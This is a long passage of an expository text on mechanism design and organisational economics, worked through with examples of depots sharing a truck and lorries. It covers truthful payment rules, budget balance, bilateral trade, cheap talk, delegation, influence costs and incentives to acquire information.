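Head office could also charge each division a fixed fee of 15, whatever it reports. This would cover the shortfall here without changing the incentive to report honestly. But if the divisions valued the warehouse at 70 and 40, the fees would raise 30 to cover a shortfall of only 10, and if they valued it at 5 each, they would each pay 15 even though the warehouse would not be built. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that more elaborate fees cannot solve this problem in general, because no mechanism that always makes the efficient decision and has honesty as a dominant strategy can balance its budget for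 every combination of values.

Collusion is even more expensive here than with the truck. If each division claims the warehouse is worth 100 to it, each division's claim appears to cover the whole cost for the other. Neither then pays anything, and head office pays for the entire building.

In the truck example, the problem is a surplus, because head office collects 33.3 on an average morning. Inside a firm this hardly matters, since the money only moves from one account to another. Two independent firms sharing a truck would have to give the money to an outsider. They could not give half of it to the loser, because the loser's report sets the price and it would then gain by raising its report. If the 33.3 goes to an outsider, the two firms together keep on average only 33.3 of the truck's 66.7. They would do better to toss a coin, which yields 50 on average and requires no payment.

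### Paying for the expected effect on others

Accepting a weaker form of honesty makes it possible to balance the budget. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet compared mechanisms that ignore agents' beliefs about one another with mechanisms that use those beliefs. In the second kind, an agent's payment can reflect the average effect her report would have on the others, rather than its actual effect. Economists call this the expected-externality mechanism.

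Suppose the north manager reports r. The south depot then gets the truck only when its own value is above r, so its expected benefit is 50 − r²/200. The south depot pays the north depot this amount, and the north depot pays the south depot an amount calculated in the same way from the south depot's report. These payments combine into a single transfer between the depots, so no money enters or leaves the pair. The depot with the higher report pays the other the difference between the squares of the two reports, divided by 200. If the north depot reports 80 and the south depot reports 40, the north depot gets the truck and pays the south depot 24.

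A manager with value v who reports r against an honest colleague expects to gain vr/100 − r²/200 + 16.7. This is greatest when r equals v, so she does best by reporting honestly, and the truck yields the full 66.7.

However, she must not know too much about the other depot. Suppose the truck is worth 80 to the north depot, and its manager hears that the south manager will report 90. If she reports honestly, she does not get the truck and receives 8.5. If she reports 91, she gets a truck worth 80 to her and pays only 0.9. The VCG rule does not have this weakness, because she would have to pay 90 for the truck. The expected-externality mechanism therefore requires the designer and the agents to agree on how likely each value is. The agents' beliefs must also satisfy a further condition, and the simplest way to meet it is for each agent's value to reveal nothing about the others'.

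In *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, Hellwig (2021) studied a case in which a common shock affects everybody's values. He found that a generalised version of the mechanism still provides the efficient amount of a public good and balances the budget, but cannot do both if it must also be weakly robust.

Some agents may also be better off staying out. Suppose the north depot owns the truck and values it at 100. The depot keeps that 100 if it stays out, but can expect only 66.7 from the mechanism. An owner gains by joining only if it values the truck at less than about 18. If the depots instead own the truck jointly and would otherwise toss a coin for it, both gain by taking part, whatever the truck is worth to them. A depot that values the truck at 50, for instance, expects 29.2 from the mechanism and 25 from the coin toss.

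### One seller and one buyer

Adding an entry fee paid by the south depot would not always persuade the owner to take part. The south depot expects 16.7 from the mechanism even if the truck is worth nothing to it, so it can afford to pay that amount to the north depot. With the fee, an owner to whom the truck is worth 100 would expect 83.3, which is still 16.7 too little.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can close this gap. In their model, a seller owns one object and a buyer may want it. Each trader's value is independent of the other's and may fall anywhere in a range, and the two ranges overlap. Both traders are risk neutral, meaning they care only about average gains, and either can refuse to take part. Under these conditions, unless an outsider contributes money, no mechanism that is incentive compatible, even in the looser sense, produces a trade whenever the buyer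 values the object more than the seller does. When both values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the smallest sufficient subsidy is a sixth of the range, or 16.7.

The condition that values can fall anywhere in the range is essential. Suppose the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer. If they trade at a fixed price of 2 whenever both are willing, they never miss a worthwhile trade, and neither has a reason to lie. But if each side's value has even a small chance of falling anywhere between those two numbers, efficient trade becomes impossible.

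Without a subsidy, the traders must give up some worthwhile trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated that when both values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best the traders can do is to trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. A simple game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson achieves this. Both traders name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of his value plus 25, and the buyer offers two thirds of hers plus 8.3. A seller with a value of 20 asks for 38.3 and a buyer with a value of 60 offers 48.3, so they trade at 43.3. If the seller's value is 40 instead, he asks for 51.7 and they don't trade, although both could have gained.

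The traders miss 44% of the worthwhile trades in this way, but those are the ones with the smallest gains. If they made every worthwhile trade, their average gain would be 16.7, a sixth of the range. Under the best mechanism it is 14.1, or 9/64 of the range, which is about 84% of the maximum. A broker who controls the trade and maximises his own profit arranges a sale only when the values are at least 50 apart. This reduces the average total gain to 8.3, half the maximum, and the broker keeps half of that 8.3.

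Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the impossibility depends on how the traders value money. If the traders are risk-averse enough, or if the object's worth to them depends strongly enough on their wealth, they can trade efficiently despite their private information. An earlier draft of the paper explains that the mechanism must then sometimes assign the object at random when the two values are nearly equal. The loss also depends on having only two traders. Gresik and Satterthwaite explain that it approaches zero as the market grows.

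### The extra messages that selfishness requires

When honest managers speak in turn, the north manager can give her figure and the south manager only has to say whether hers is higher. Fadel and Segal asked how many more bits the group must exchange when its members are selfish, and called the difference the communication cost of selfishness.

In one example, an object is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 to the first agent and anything from 0 to 5 to the second. Honest agents need three bits, two for the first agent's value and one for the second agent's answer. The first agent ought to pay the second agent's value, but three bits do not reveal it, so her price cannot depend on it. If the price is 2.5 or less, she will claim 4 when her value is 3 and the second agent's is 3.5. If the price is more than 2.5, she will claim 1 when her value is 2 and the second agent's is 1.5, to avoid paying more than the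 object is worth to her. Five bits are enough to prevent both lies.

The extra bits are necessary because Fadel and Segal require ex post incentive compatibility here, which means that an agent would still want to be honest if she knew everyone else's information, as long as the others followed the rules. If honesty only has to be best on average, the short exchange is enough. For example, if values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the dispatcher can charge the north manager half her own report when she wins, since that is what the truck is worth on average to a south depot that values it less. Fadel and Segal prove that this works for every efficient decision, provided agents' values are independent.

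Even the stricter standard often requires little extra communication for efficient decisions. Once the agents have found the best decision, each can state what it is worth to her and be paid the sum of the values the others state. If each value takes γ bits, this adds at most γ bits per agent. The average number of bits, however, can increase by a very large factor. Two honest agents with evenly spread values can allocate one object using at most four bits on average, however precise their values are. Under the stricter standard, one agent must sometimes reveal her exact value, so the average number of bits grows without limit as values become more precise.

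For decisions that are not efficient in this sense, selfishness can greatly increase the communication needed, even when honesty only has to be best on average. Fadel and Segal describe a manager who wants one of k results and an expert who knows which action produces each result but has private preferences among the actions. If the expert is honest, the manager names the result and the expert names the action, which takes 20 bits when there are 1,024 possible results. A selfish expert who knows the manager's goal will name the action he prefers. He has no reason to lie if he must describe every link between actions and results before he hears the goal, but this takes about 8,770 bits. Fadel and Segal prove that any mechanism that keeps him honest needs at least about 410 bits. They also show that keeping agents honest never requires more than 2ᶜ − 1 bits, where c is the number of bits that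 honest agents need, because a mechanism can always ask every agent to say in advance how she would respond to each possible message.

In 2020, two groups independently settled the open question of the ex post standard, proving that keeping players honest can require exponentially more communication there too. In the example in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2020), Bob holds a long string of bits and Alice's information picks out one of them, on which the decision may depend. Honest players need to exchange only a few dozen bits even if the string has a million, because Alice can tell Bob what she knows and Bob can announce the decision. But to keep Alice honest, the difference in price between each outcome and the next must depend on one of Bob's bits. The complete price list therefore contains his whole string,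 and stating a single payment can take about as many bits as the string has.

*The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation* (Dobzinski and Ron, 2020) reached the same result and showed that randomising payments can avoid much of the extra communication. Suppose the north manager wins the truck with a report of 60 and should pay the south depot's value, which is 30. The dispatcher draws a random number between 0 and 60 and asks the south manager whether her value is higher. If she says yes, the north depot pays 60, and otherwise it pays nothing. Half of the possible numbers are below 30, so the payment averages 30, and the south manager has sent only one extra bit. For this to work, the north manager must be indifferent to the risk of paying 60, which is all the truck is worth to her.

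Fadel and Segal also asked whether truthful reporting would require much less extra communication if values had limited precision. *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Randomized Auctions* (2021) gives an example in which it would not. When a seller wants to maximise revenue from a buyer whose values have a fixed precision, a mechanism that keeps the buyer approximately honest still needs exponentially more communication than one designed for a buyer who is already honest.

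When finding the best decision is too hard, a team can settle for a fairly good one, but selfish agents may not be able to, because VCG payments make them honest only if the centre maximises total value. Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, studied three bidders, each of whom either wants one particular bundle or never values a bundle at more than the sum of its parts. Honest bidders can secure half the maximum possible value with a manageable amount of communication, but a deterministic mechanism that keeps them honest needs exponentially many bits to guarantee even 36.6% of the maximum.

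Still more communication is needed if honesty must be best whatever the others do. In a mechanism with several rounds, a spiteful or irrational bidder might respond generously to a false message and harshly to a true one. To prevent this, the mechanism must either protect the honest bidder against harsh responses or make the others commit before they hear her. Both measures limit how much bidders can use one another's messages to keep communication short.

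Rubinstein and colleagues proved that moving from the ex post standard to this stricter one can also exponentially increase the communication required. Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, shows that the problem affects even gross substitutes, the favourable case in which one price per item is enough. Under the ex post standard, a VCG mechanism can find the best allocation with a manageable amount of communication. Under the stricter standard, no deterministic mechanism with manageable communication can guarantee even a fixed share of the greatest value, if it never pays bidders or makes anyone worse off for taking part. The guaranteed share shrinks at least roughly in inverse proportion to the seventh root of the number of items. That root grows slowly, so the proof implies severe losses only when there are very many items.

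## What happens when truth cannot be paid for?

Few organisations charge their managers for getting what they ask for. A depot manager who wants more staff or a later departure usually just tells head office what she needs. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, that nobody can check and that bind nobody. Head office has not promised to use what it hears in any particular way either.

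Cheap talk cannot help allocate the truck, because each manager always wants it. In many other decisions, the manager's interests are closer to the firm's. She may want somewhat more of something than the firm would give her, but not an unlimited amount. The amount she wants then depends on the facts that head office needs, so she can convey some of them.

### Why exact claims fail and vague ones work

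Every evening a lorry collects parcels from the north depot, and the dispatcher decides how long it should wait for late ones. The dispatcher wants the delay that is best for the firm, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 hour, but only the depot's manager knows what it is. She wants the lorry to wait 0.1 hours (six minutes) longer than that, because she has to deal with the customers whose parcels miss it. This difference is her bias. Each person's loss is the square of the gap between the actual delay and the one he or she wants.

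Suppose the dispatcher believes her figures. When the best delay is 0.4, she reports 0.5 and gets exactly what she wants. If the dispatcher learns to subtract 0.1, she will report 0.6 instead. No correction can solve this, because whenever the dispatcher can work out the exact delay from her report, she gains by sending the report that fits a delay 0.1 longer.

Suppose the manager can only say "short" or "long". The dispatcher takes "short" to mean that the best delay for the firm is below 0.3 hours and "long" to mean that it is above. He waits the average of the range he infers, which is 0.15 hours after "short" and 0.65 after "long". The manager can no longer exaggerate by a few minutes, because her only options are half an hour apart. The halfway point between them is 0.4, so she prefers the longer wait if the delay she wants is above 0.4, which happens when the best delay for the firm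 is above 0.3. She therefore reports truthfully without being paid to.

The cut-off must be 0.3. If the dispatcher thought it was 0.5, he would wait 0.25 or 0.75 hours, and a manager whose best delay was 0.45 would say "long". The upper range is longer than the lower because the dispatcher has to discount claims in the direction of her bias.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under standard assumptions a biased adviser always tells the decision-maker only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Their proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected without changing the theorem.

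In the lorry example, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 hours. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 hours, but only one hour is available, so there can be at most two. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the second range would have to be at least an hour longer than the first, which leaves no room for the first, so the manager can convey nothing.

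With a bias of 0.1, the dispatcher's expected squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if he hears nothing and always waits half an hour. The manager's lack of credibility hurts her too. Her average loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if she could bind herself to tell the truth, because the dispatcher would then always choose the best delay for the firm. She would make that promise in the morning, but by the evening, when she knows about the parcels, she would want to break it.

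Talk can also fail when the bias is small. If the dispatcher ignores everything the manager says, she has no reason to make her words informative, and he is then right to ignore them. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer the outcome with the most ranges before the adviser learns the facts. If they reach it, the decision-maker does better the closer their preferences are.

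All this assumes that the manager can make any claim, true or false. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but not falsify it. If the manager could show the dispatcher a reliable parcel count, she would do so when it justified a long delay. The dispatcher would then treat silence as a sign that the best delay was short, which would push managers with middling counts to show theirs as well. Cheap talk is therefore the right model for judgements and forecasts, but a poor one for facts that records can verify.

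### Letting the manager decide

The dispatcher can also stop asking and let the manager set the delay. She will always make it 0.1 too long, but the firm's loss is only 0.01, a third of what it is when she advises and he decides. The firm accepts a small error every evening in exchange for making full use of what she knows.

In this example, the error from talk is 1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3, where b is the bias and n is the number of ranges the manager can convey. With two ranges, the second term alone is b², which equals the entire error from letting her decide. With more ranges, that term is larger. Delegation therefore gives a smaller error than talk whenever talk can convey any information.

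| Bias | Ranges she can convey | Squared error if she advises | Squared error if she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.160 |

Delegation remains better even when the bias is too large for talk to be useful, until the bias reaches about 0.29. Above that, the dispatcher should keep the decision and wait half an hour every evening. Consulting her and then deciding, as many managers believe they do, is never his best option.

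Wouter Dessein worked out this comparison in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). He found that delegation is the worse choice when the conflict of interest is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Suppose the dispatcher already knows that the best delay is between 0.4 and 0.6 hours. If he always chooses 0.5, his expected squared error is 0.003, so he should not hand the decision to a manager with a bias of 0.1. This ignores any effect of authority on how hard she looks for the facts.

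Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A manager who expects a veto has reason to choose something the dispatcher will accept, so her choice reflects less of what she knows. The same problem arises when the dispatcher formally delegates the decision but can still overrule it. Once the manager has announced a delay of 0.7 hours, the dispatcher can infer that 0.6 would be best and will be tempted to overrule her. If she expects that, her decision is in effect another report to the dispatcher.

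A firm that deals with such decisions repeatedly has a reason to resist the temptation. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, studied a long-lived principal who faces a series of short-lived agents. They found that for small biases the best scheme lets the agent decide up to a threshold. In the lorry example, the best limit is 0.9 hours. It binds only when the best delay is above 0.8 hours, and it lowers the expected squared error from 0.010 to 0.0087.

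Advice can work better than delegation if it passes through a suitable intermediary. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official garbles the message to suit himself, but this leaves the junior official unsure what effect an exaggeration will have, so he has less reason to exaggerate. For some degrees of disagreement, the minister does better with this arrangement than by delegating.

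### Two departures that have to match

So far there has been only one decision to make. Now suppose a lorry leaves each of the two depots in the evening and the lorries meet at a hub to exchange parcels, so whichever arrives first has to wait. Only the manager of each depot knows its best departure time, which is equally likely to be any time between 7 and 9 o'clock. Head office can set both times after hearing from the managers, or the managers can talk to each other and then each set their own.

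*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) analyses this choice. In the model, each division loses the square of the gap between its decision and its own best one, plus δ times the square of the gap between the two divisions' decisions. A higher δ means coordination matters more. Head office cares about the divisions' total profit. Each manager puts weight λ on her own division's profit and 1 − λ on the other's, where λ is between a half and one. Nobody can commit to using reports in a particular way, so all communication is cheap talk.

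Suppose that managers care only about their own depots and that δ is 1. The north depot's best time is 8.30. If head office believed this and knew nothing about the south depot, it would send the north lorry at 8.18 and the south lorry at 8.12. The north manager wants her lorry to leave closer to 8.30, and would get the result she likes best if head office believed that her depot's best time was 8.45. She exaggerates because head office gives more weight to the south depot than she does.

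She has even more reason to exaggerate to the south manager. If he believed the truth, he would leave at 8.10 on average, but she wants him to leave at 8.30 so that she can do the same. He would leave at 8.30 only if he believed her best time was 9.30. Managers therefore tell head office more than they tell each other.

This changes as coordination becomes more important. Head office then pulls both departures further towards the middle, so the north manager has to exaggerate more to move her own lorry. With δ at 4, she would like head office to believe 8.54. The south manager becomes more anxious to avoid a mismatch and more willing to adjust to her, so she would like him to believe 9.07 or 9.08, rather than 9.30 as before. As δ grows without limit, both figures approach 9 o'clock.

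A manager whose best time is exactly 8 o'clock has no reason to exaggerate. Managers' reports can therefore be very precise when their best times are near 8 o'clock, but they become less precise the further those times are from it. Alonso and colleagues' formulas give the following results for managers who care only about their own depots. "Unknown" is the share of the variance in a depot's best time that remains after the managers have talked, and the costs are multiples of the combined variance of the two best times.

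| δ | Unknown to head office | Unknown to the other manager | Cost if head office decides | Cost if the managers decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 23.4% | 0.166 | 0.158 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 18.2% | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 12.9% | 15.6% | 0.539 | 0.567 |
| 100 | 14.2% | 14.3% | 0.570 | 0.572 |

When coordination hardly matters, the managers should decide, because each knows her own best time exactly. When it matters more, head office does better, but its advantage shrinks again when coordination matters most, because the managers are then also keen to match each other's times. *Governing Adaptation* (Rantakari, 2008), which independently developed a very similar model, stresses this pattern, in which the case for central control is strongest when the firm has to balance coordination against local needs.

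If the managers' interests are close enough, they do better than head office at every level of δ. Alonso and colleagues prove this for any λ above a half and below 17/28, so a manager gives her own division less than about 61% of the weight. Managers whose aims almost match the firm's make almost the right decisions with the information they have, so their slight bias does little harm. The information lost in communication matters more. Head office loses some of what it needs to set each departure, while each manager loses only part of what she needs to predict the other manager's departure.

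The difference can be small, however. With λ at 0.55 and δ at 4, the formulas give a cost of 0.4839 if the managers decide and 0.4845 if head office does, compared with a minimum of 0.4706 under full information. When the managers care only about their own depots, these costs rise to 0.567 and 0.539. In this example, the firm gains far more from aligning the managers' interests than from changing who decides.

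The result also depends on head office being unable to commit to a rule for using the managers' reports. If it could, the revelation principle would apply, and central control would always be at least as good as leaving the decisions to the managers.

Differences between the divisions affect whether head office or the managers should decide. If the north manager decides first and the south manager sees her decision, she moves closer to her own best time, knowing he will have to follow. Alonso and colleagues find that head office then does better than the managers at any given λ if coordination is important enough, but the managers still do better if their interests are close enough for the given δ.

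Rantakari considers giving one division's manager control of both decisions. Other things being equal, that manager should be the one who cares less about coordination. Either manager would make the two departure times match well enough, but she might set both to suit her own depot. The firm should therefore choose the manager of the depot for which the right local time matters more.

The evidence for these models was informal when they appeared. Alonso and colleagues knew of no econometric study that tested their predictions, so they pointed to two firms. Before 1918, division managers at General Motors had contracts that gave them a share of their own division's profits, whatever the corporation earned. Alfred Sloan, its long-time president, later set up committees in which managers exchanged information but kept their authority, and the company introduced a bonus plan that also rewarded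 contributions to the corporation's profit. Sloan thought the plan had done almost as much as the committees to make decentralisation work. In the 1990s, the exploration division of British Petroleum made a similar pair of changes after splitting itself into almost 50 semi-autonomous units. Both cases fit the claim that managers need aligned interests to coordinate without head office, but each firm changed pay and communication together, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated.

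### What head office tells the managers first

A manager's reason to exaggerate can also depend on what she knows when she reports. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models two managers who each know whether local conditions call for more or less activity. Each also privately favours a stronger or weaker response than the firm does. An AI assistant announces the firm's forecast of how large the adjustment should be, passes on the managers' reports unchanged, and leaves the managers to act.

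An exact forecast helps the managers choose the right scale, but it can also give them a reason to misreport. When the forecast is high, a manager with moderate preferences gains by claiming stronger ones, because this leads her colleague to make a larger adjustment. If coordination matters little, the firm may do better with a vaguer forecast that keeps the managers honest.

If coordination matters a lot, the firm should publish the whole forecast and ask managers only whether local conditions call for more or less. A manager who knows how far her colleague privately wants to go will accommodate him, even though the firm does not share his wish, so a truthful report can make the firm's result worse. Managers may also report local conditions truthfully if the forecast comes afterwards but not if it comes first. Sinchaisri and Wang point out that the go-between could be a human rather than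 a machine, given the same information and ability to commit.

### When it pays not to listen

In practice, managers spend working hours trying to get their way. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), call the resulting losses influence costs. These include the time people spend lobbying, the bad decisions that follow from distorted information, and the losses caused by any rules the organisation adopts to limit lobbying.

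Knowing what the truck is worth to each depot gains the firm only 16.7 a morning. If the managers spend time worth more than that making their case, the firm would do better to toss a coin, even if everything they said were true.

The waste is greatest when the decision matters to the staff but not to the firm. Suppose a new van is worth 100 to either of two depots, and each manager's chance of getting it equals her share of the total effort spent on lobbying. Each will then spend 25, so half the van's value is lost in a contest whose result doesn't matter to the firm. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, concludes that an efficient organisation limits its executives' discretion over such decisions.

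Managers could try to discourage lobbying by promising to ignore it, but that promise is hard to keep. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of a firm that tries to motivate its workers by promising to promote the most productive one. When the time comes, the firm would rather promote whoever is best qualified for the new job. Workers foresee this and take time away from their current work to polish their credentials. As long as managers are free to act on whatever they hear, their staff have a reason to try to influence what they hear.

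A decision-maker who understands the staff's motives can sometimes correct for their distortions, as the dispatcher does when he hears "long". Milgrom and Roberts doubt that this works in complicated cases. When the US Congress decides on military spending, it cannot separate rivalry between the services and personal ambition from real concern for national security, because all three motivate the same requests.

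Milgrom and Roberts use influence costs to explain why a large firm cannot simply buy a smaller one and leave it alone. In late 1980 the conglomerate Tenneco acquired Houston Oil and Minerals, intending to run it as an independent subsidiary. Within a year Houston had lost 34% of its managers, 25% of its explorationists and 19% of its production staff. Houston had paid large bonuses to key people, and a Tenneco executive said of pay that "we have to ensure internal equity". Milgrom and Roberts suggest that staff in other divisions may have coveted those bonuses. Before the merger, nobody at Tenneco could have lobbied about them, because nobody there had the power to change them. Milgrom and Roberts also allow that Tenneco's executives may have misjudged what would happen if they cut pay, so the case illustrates the theory but does not test it.

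Organisations can also reduce what their members stand to gain from lobbying. Some universities make each school cover its costs from its own revenue, so a department has less to gain from complaining that another is better off. Milgrom and Roberts describe Japanese firms that consulted their employees widely but gave key staff lifetime employment, kept pay differences within age groups small and promoted largely by seniority. These policies left employees with little personal stake in the firm's decisions.

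Each of these remedies has a drawback. A school that lives on its own revenue may go without money that it would have used better than another school. Limiting contact between decision-makers and the people affected reduces lobbying, but it also stops a manager who really does need the truck that morning from asking for it. A firm that promotes by seniority will sometimes promote the wrong person, even though her colleagues could have said who would do the job better.

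## Who will bear the cost of finding things out?

Head office usually cannot see whether a manager has gone through the morning's orders properly. She will do so only if her own gain outweighs the effort, and that gain may be larger or smaller than the group's.

### Truthful payments can also reward learning

If the depot that wins the truck pays the amount the other depot reported, a manager who has not checked her orders does best to report 50, the truck's average value to her depot.

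If neither manager has checked, whoever gets the truck pays 50 for something worth 50 on average and gains nothing. If only the north manager checks, she takes the truck at 50 when it is worth more than that to her. This happens half the time, and she is then 25 better off on average, so checking gains her 12.5 overall. The firm gains the same amount, because her honest report raises the truck's average yield from 50 to 62.5.

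Now suppose the south manager has checked. If the north manager reports 50 without checking, she gets the truck half the time and pays 25 on average when she does, for an expected profit of 12.5. If she checks, she still gets the truck half the time, but it is then worth 66.7 to her on average and she pays 33.3, so her expected profit is 16.7. Checking gains her 4.2, which is also what the firm gains from the second figure. If checking costs 5, one manager will check and the other will not, which is what a team would choose.

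An agent's own gain from inquiry matches the group's gain because VCG payments let her keep everything her inquiry adds for the group. Bergemann and Välimäki (2002) proved this in *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design* for every setting in which an agent's value does not depend on what the others know. In these settings, the VCG mechanism gives agents the right incentives to learn, even in secret, and selects the efficient decision given what they have learned.

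The managers still have to settle who checks. The one who does gets 12.5 minus the cost of 5, while the other gets the full 12.5, so each would rather leave it to her colleague. If they cannot agree, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is for each to check at random on 90% of mornings. Both then usually check, and the average yield after costs is 56.8 instead of 57.5.

Balancing the budget also gives a manager a reason to find out what her colleague will report. The expected-externality mechanism still rewards her correctly for learning her own value, but it rewards her even more for learning his report, because she can then narrowly outbid him, or report zero and collect the largest possible payment. Knowing his report is worth 19.2 to her on an average morning, although it does nothing for the firm.

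### When one depot's facts matter to the other

Private and group gains no longer match if one depot's facts affect the truck's value to the other. Suppose the truck is worth more to the south depot when the north depot has a backlog, because the south depot could deliver some of those parcels. Each depot has a local figure between 0 and 100, and the truck's value to a depot is that depot's figure plus half the other's.

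If the north figure is 80 and the south figure is 40, the truck is worth 100 to the north depot and 80 to the south depot, so the firm gains 20 by sending it north rather than south. To keep managers reporting honestly, the one who gets the truck must pay what it would be worth to her if her own figure only equalled the other depot's. The north manager therefore pays 60 and gains 40, twice the firm's gain. A price that rose with her own figure would remove this extra profit, but it would also give her a reason to understate that figure.

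*Information Acquisition in Interdependent Value Auctions* (Bergemann, Shi and Valimaki, 2008) shows that if each agent's value is his own figure plus α times the others' figures, the group's gain from an inquiry is 1 − α times the private gain. With α at a half, a manager still gains 12.5 from checking when the other manager has not checked and 4.2 when the other has, but the firm gains only 6.25 in the first case and 2.1 in the second. If checking costs 4, both managers check although only one should, and if it costs 8, one manager checks although neither should.

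In the extreme case, where α is 1, the object is worth the same to everyone. Companies bidding for such a takeover target may each pay consultants to value it, although knowing the value cannot improve the choice of owner. When α is negative, good news for one agent is bad news for the others, and agents learn too little. For example, when α is −0.5, the first inquiry is worth 18.75 to the group but only 12.5 to the agent who makes it, so nobody makes it if it costs 15.

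Agents can learn too little even when α is positive. Bergemann and colleagues give an example in which two bidders' figures lie between −5 and 1, with an average of −2, and α is again a half. If only one bidder looks, the most she can expect the object to be worth to her is 0, since 1 minus half of 2 is 0. Neither therefore has a reason to look first, although if both looked they would sometimes discover that the object is worth having.

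In less regular cases, an agent's information may be useful only for choosing between two other agents. The manager of a third depot might be able to find out that a road is closed, which matters a lot to the north depot and hardly at all to the south depot. If she never gets the truck herself, she gains nothing from the auction by finding out.

Bergemann and Välimäki proved that when one agent's information affects what an outcome is worth to another, a mechanism generally cannot both give agents the right incentives to gather information and use that information efficiently. Designers may be able to do both if the agents' information is statistically related, but the payments then depend on the exact form of the relationship.

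### Too little inquiry when the benefit is shared

Sharing the firm's profit equally between the managers removes their reason to lie, but it also halves what each gains from checking. If neither has checked, the first honest figure is worth 12.5 to the firm but only 6.25 to the manager who supplies it. If she values the time and effort of checking at 8, she will not do it, and neither will her colleague. The truck then yields 50 a morning, when it could yield 54.5 after subtracting the 8 for checking.

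If the managers also shared the cost of checking, each would bear 4 and gain 6.25, so they would agree to check. They could easily split a consultant's bill, but the cost of one person's attention is harder to share because nobody else can observe it. Managers who split the profit but bear the cost of their own effort are therefore not quite a team, even if they always tell each other the truth.

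*Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) studies committees of identical people who gather costly information and then vote. Because everyone benefits from a better decision, whoever did the work, the information is a public good, and members gather less of it than would be best for the group.

Suppose three managers have to choose between two sites for a hub. The right choice is worth 100 to each of them, and neither site looks better at first. Each can study the plans at a cost of 9, which lets her identify the better site 90% of the time. If only one does so and the others follow her advice, the group is right 90% of the time. If all three study the plans and follow the majority, they are right 97.2% of the time. The improvement is worth 21.6 to the group, and the two extra studies cost 18. But if one of the three stops studying, the chance of a right choice only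 falls back to 90%. She loses 7.2 and saves 9, so the group cannot keep all three studying.

The decision rule affects how much work members do, because a member's effort matters only when her vote can change the result. Persico found that requiring a large majority, or unanimity, to overturn the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. In a committee of twelve that requires unanimity, a member's vote can change the result only if the other eleven vote for the change. When the change is right, all eleven vote for it 57% of the time if each is right 95% of the time, but only 0.4% of the time if each is right 60% of the time.

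Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Information Acquisition in Committees*, found that the best rule may deliberately make poor use of what members report. Suppose the hub's managers commit to following the lone dissenter one time in ten when their reports split two to one. If all three study the plans, they are right 95% of the time instead of 97.2%. If one of them makes up her report, they are right only 86% of the time. That drop of slightly more than 9 percentage points is enough to make her study the plans.

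The distortion gets three informed reports instead of one and raises the chance of a right choice from 90% to 95%. This gain is not worth the extra study if only the three managers benefit, but it may be if many other depots will use the hub. Gerardi and Yariv have such cases in mind when they assume a designer who cares about the quality of the decision but not about the members' effort. The rule also has to be binding, because once the managers have reported honestly, they would all rather follow the majority every time. If members could prove that they had done the work, a large enough committee would not need the distortion.

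### Prices that reveal too much

Hayek's users of tin learn from its price that the metal has become scarcer, without studying the mines. But somebody has to study the mines, and that person must be able to profit from what they learn before everyone else can infer it from the price.

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, analysed this question using a market with a safe asset and a risky one. Any trader can pay for research that reveals part of the risky asset's future return. Informed traders buy when the news is good and push the price up. The others therefore treat a high price as a sign of good news, but they cannot be sure, because the supply of the asset also varies in ways they cannot see. This variation, which economists call noise, hides some of what the informed traders know and lets them profit from it.

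As more traders do the research, their orders move the price more, and it gives away more of what they know. Their advantage shrinks until, in equilibrium, being informed is worth just what it costs. In the model, when some traders do the research and others do not, the share of the research findings that the price fails to reveal is

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

where ρ is the correlation between the price and the findings, a measures the traders' aversion to risk and c is the cost of the research. The number n compares the part of the return's variance that research can reveal with the part that it cannot. If the two parts are equal and ac is 0.1, the price reveals 78% of the findings. Halving the cost raises this to 89%.

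The amount of noise does not appear in the formula because, in this model, its two effects cancel out exactly. More noise makes the price less informative at first, but this raises the profit from research and draws in more traders.

Without noise, the price reveals everything as soon as anyone does the research. Each informed trader then sees that he could save the cost of research and learn just as much from the price. But if nobody does the research, the price reveals nothing, and someone can profit by doing it, provided it is not too expensive. Neither situation can last, so the market has no equilibrium. As noise disappears, trade does too, because traders who believe nearly the same thing have little reason to trade.

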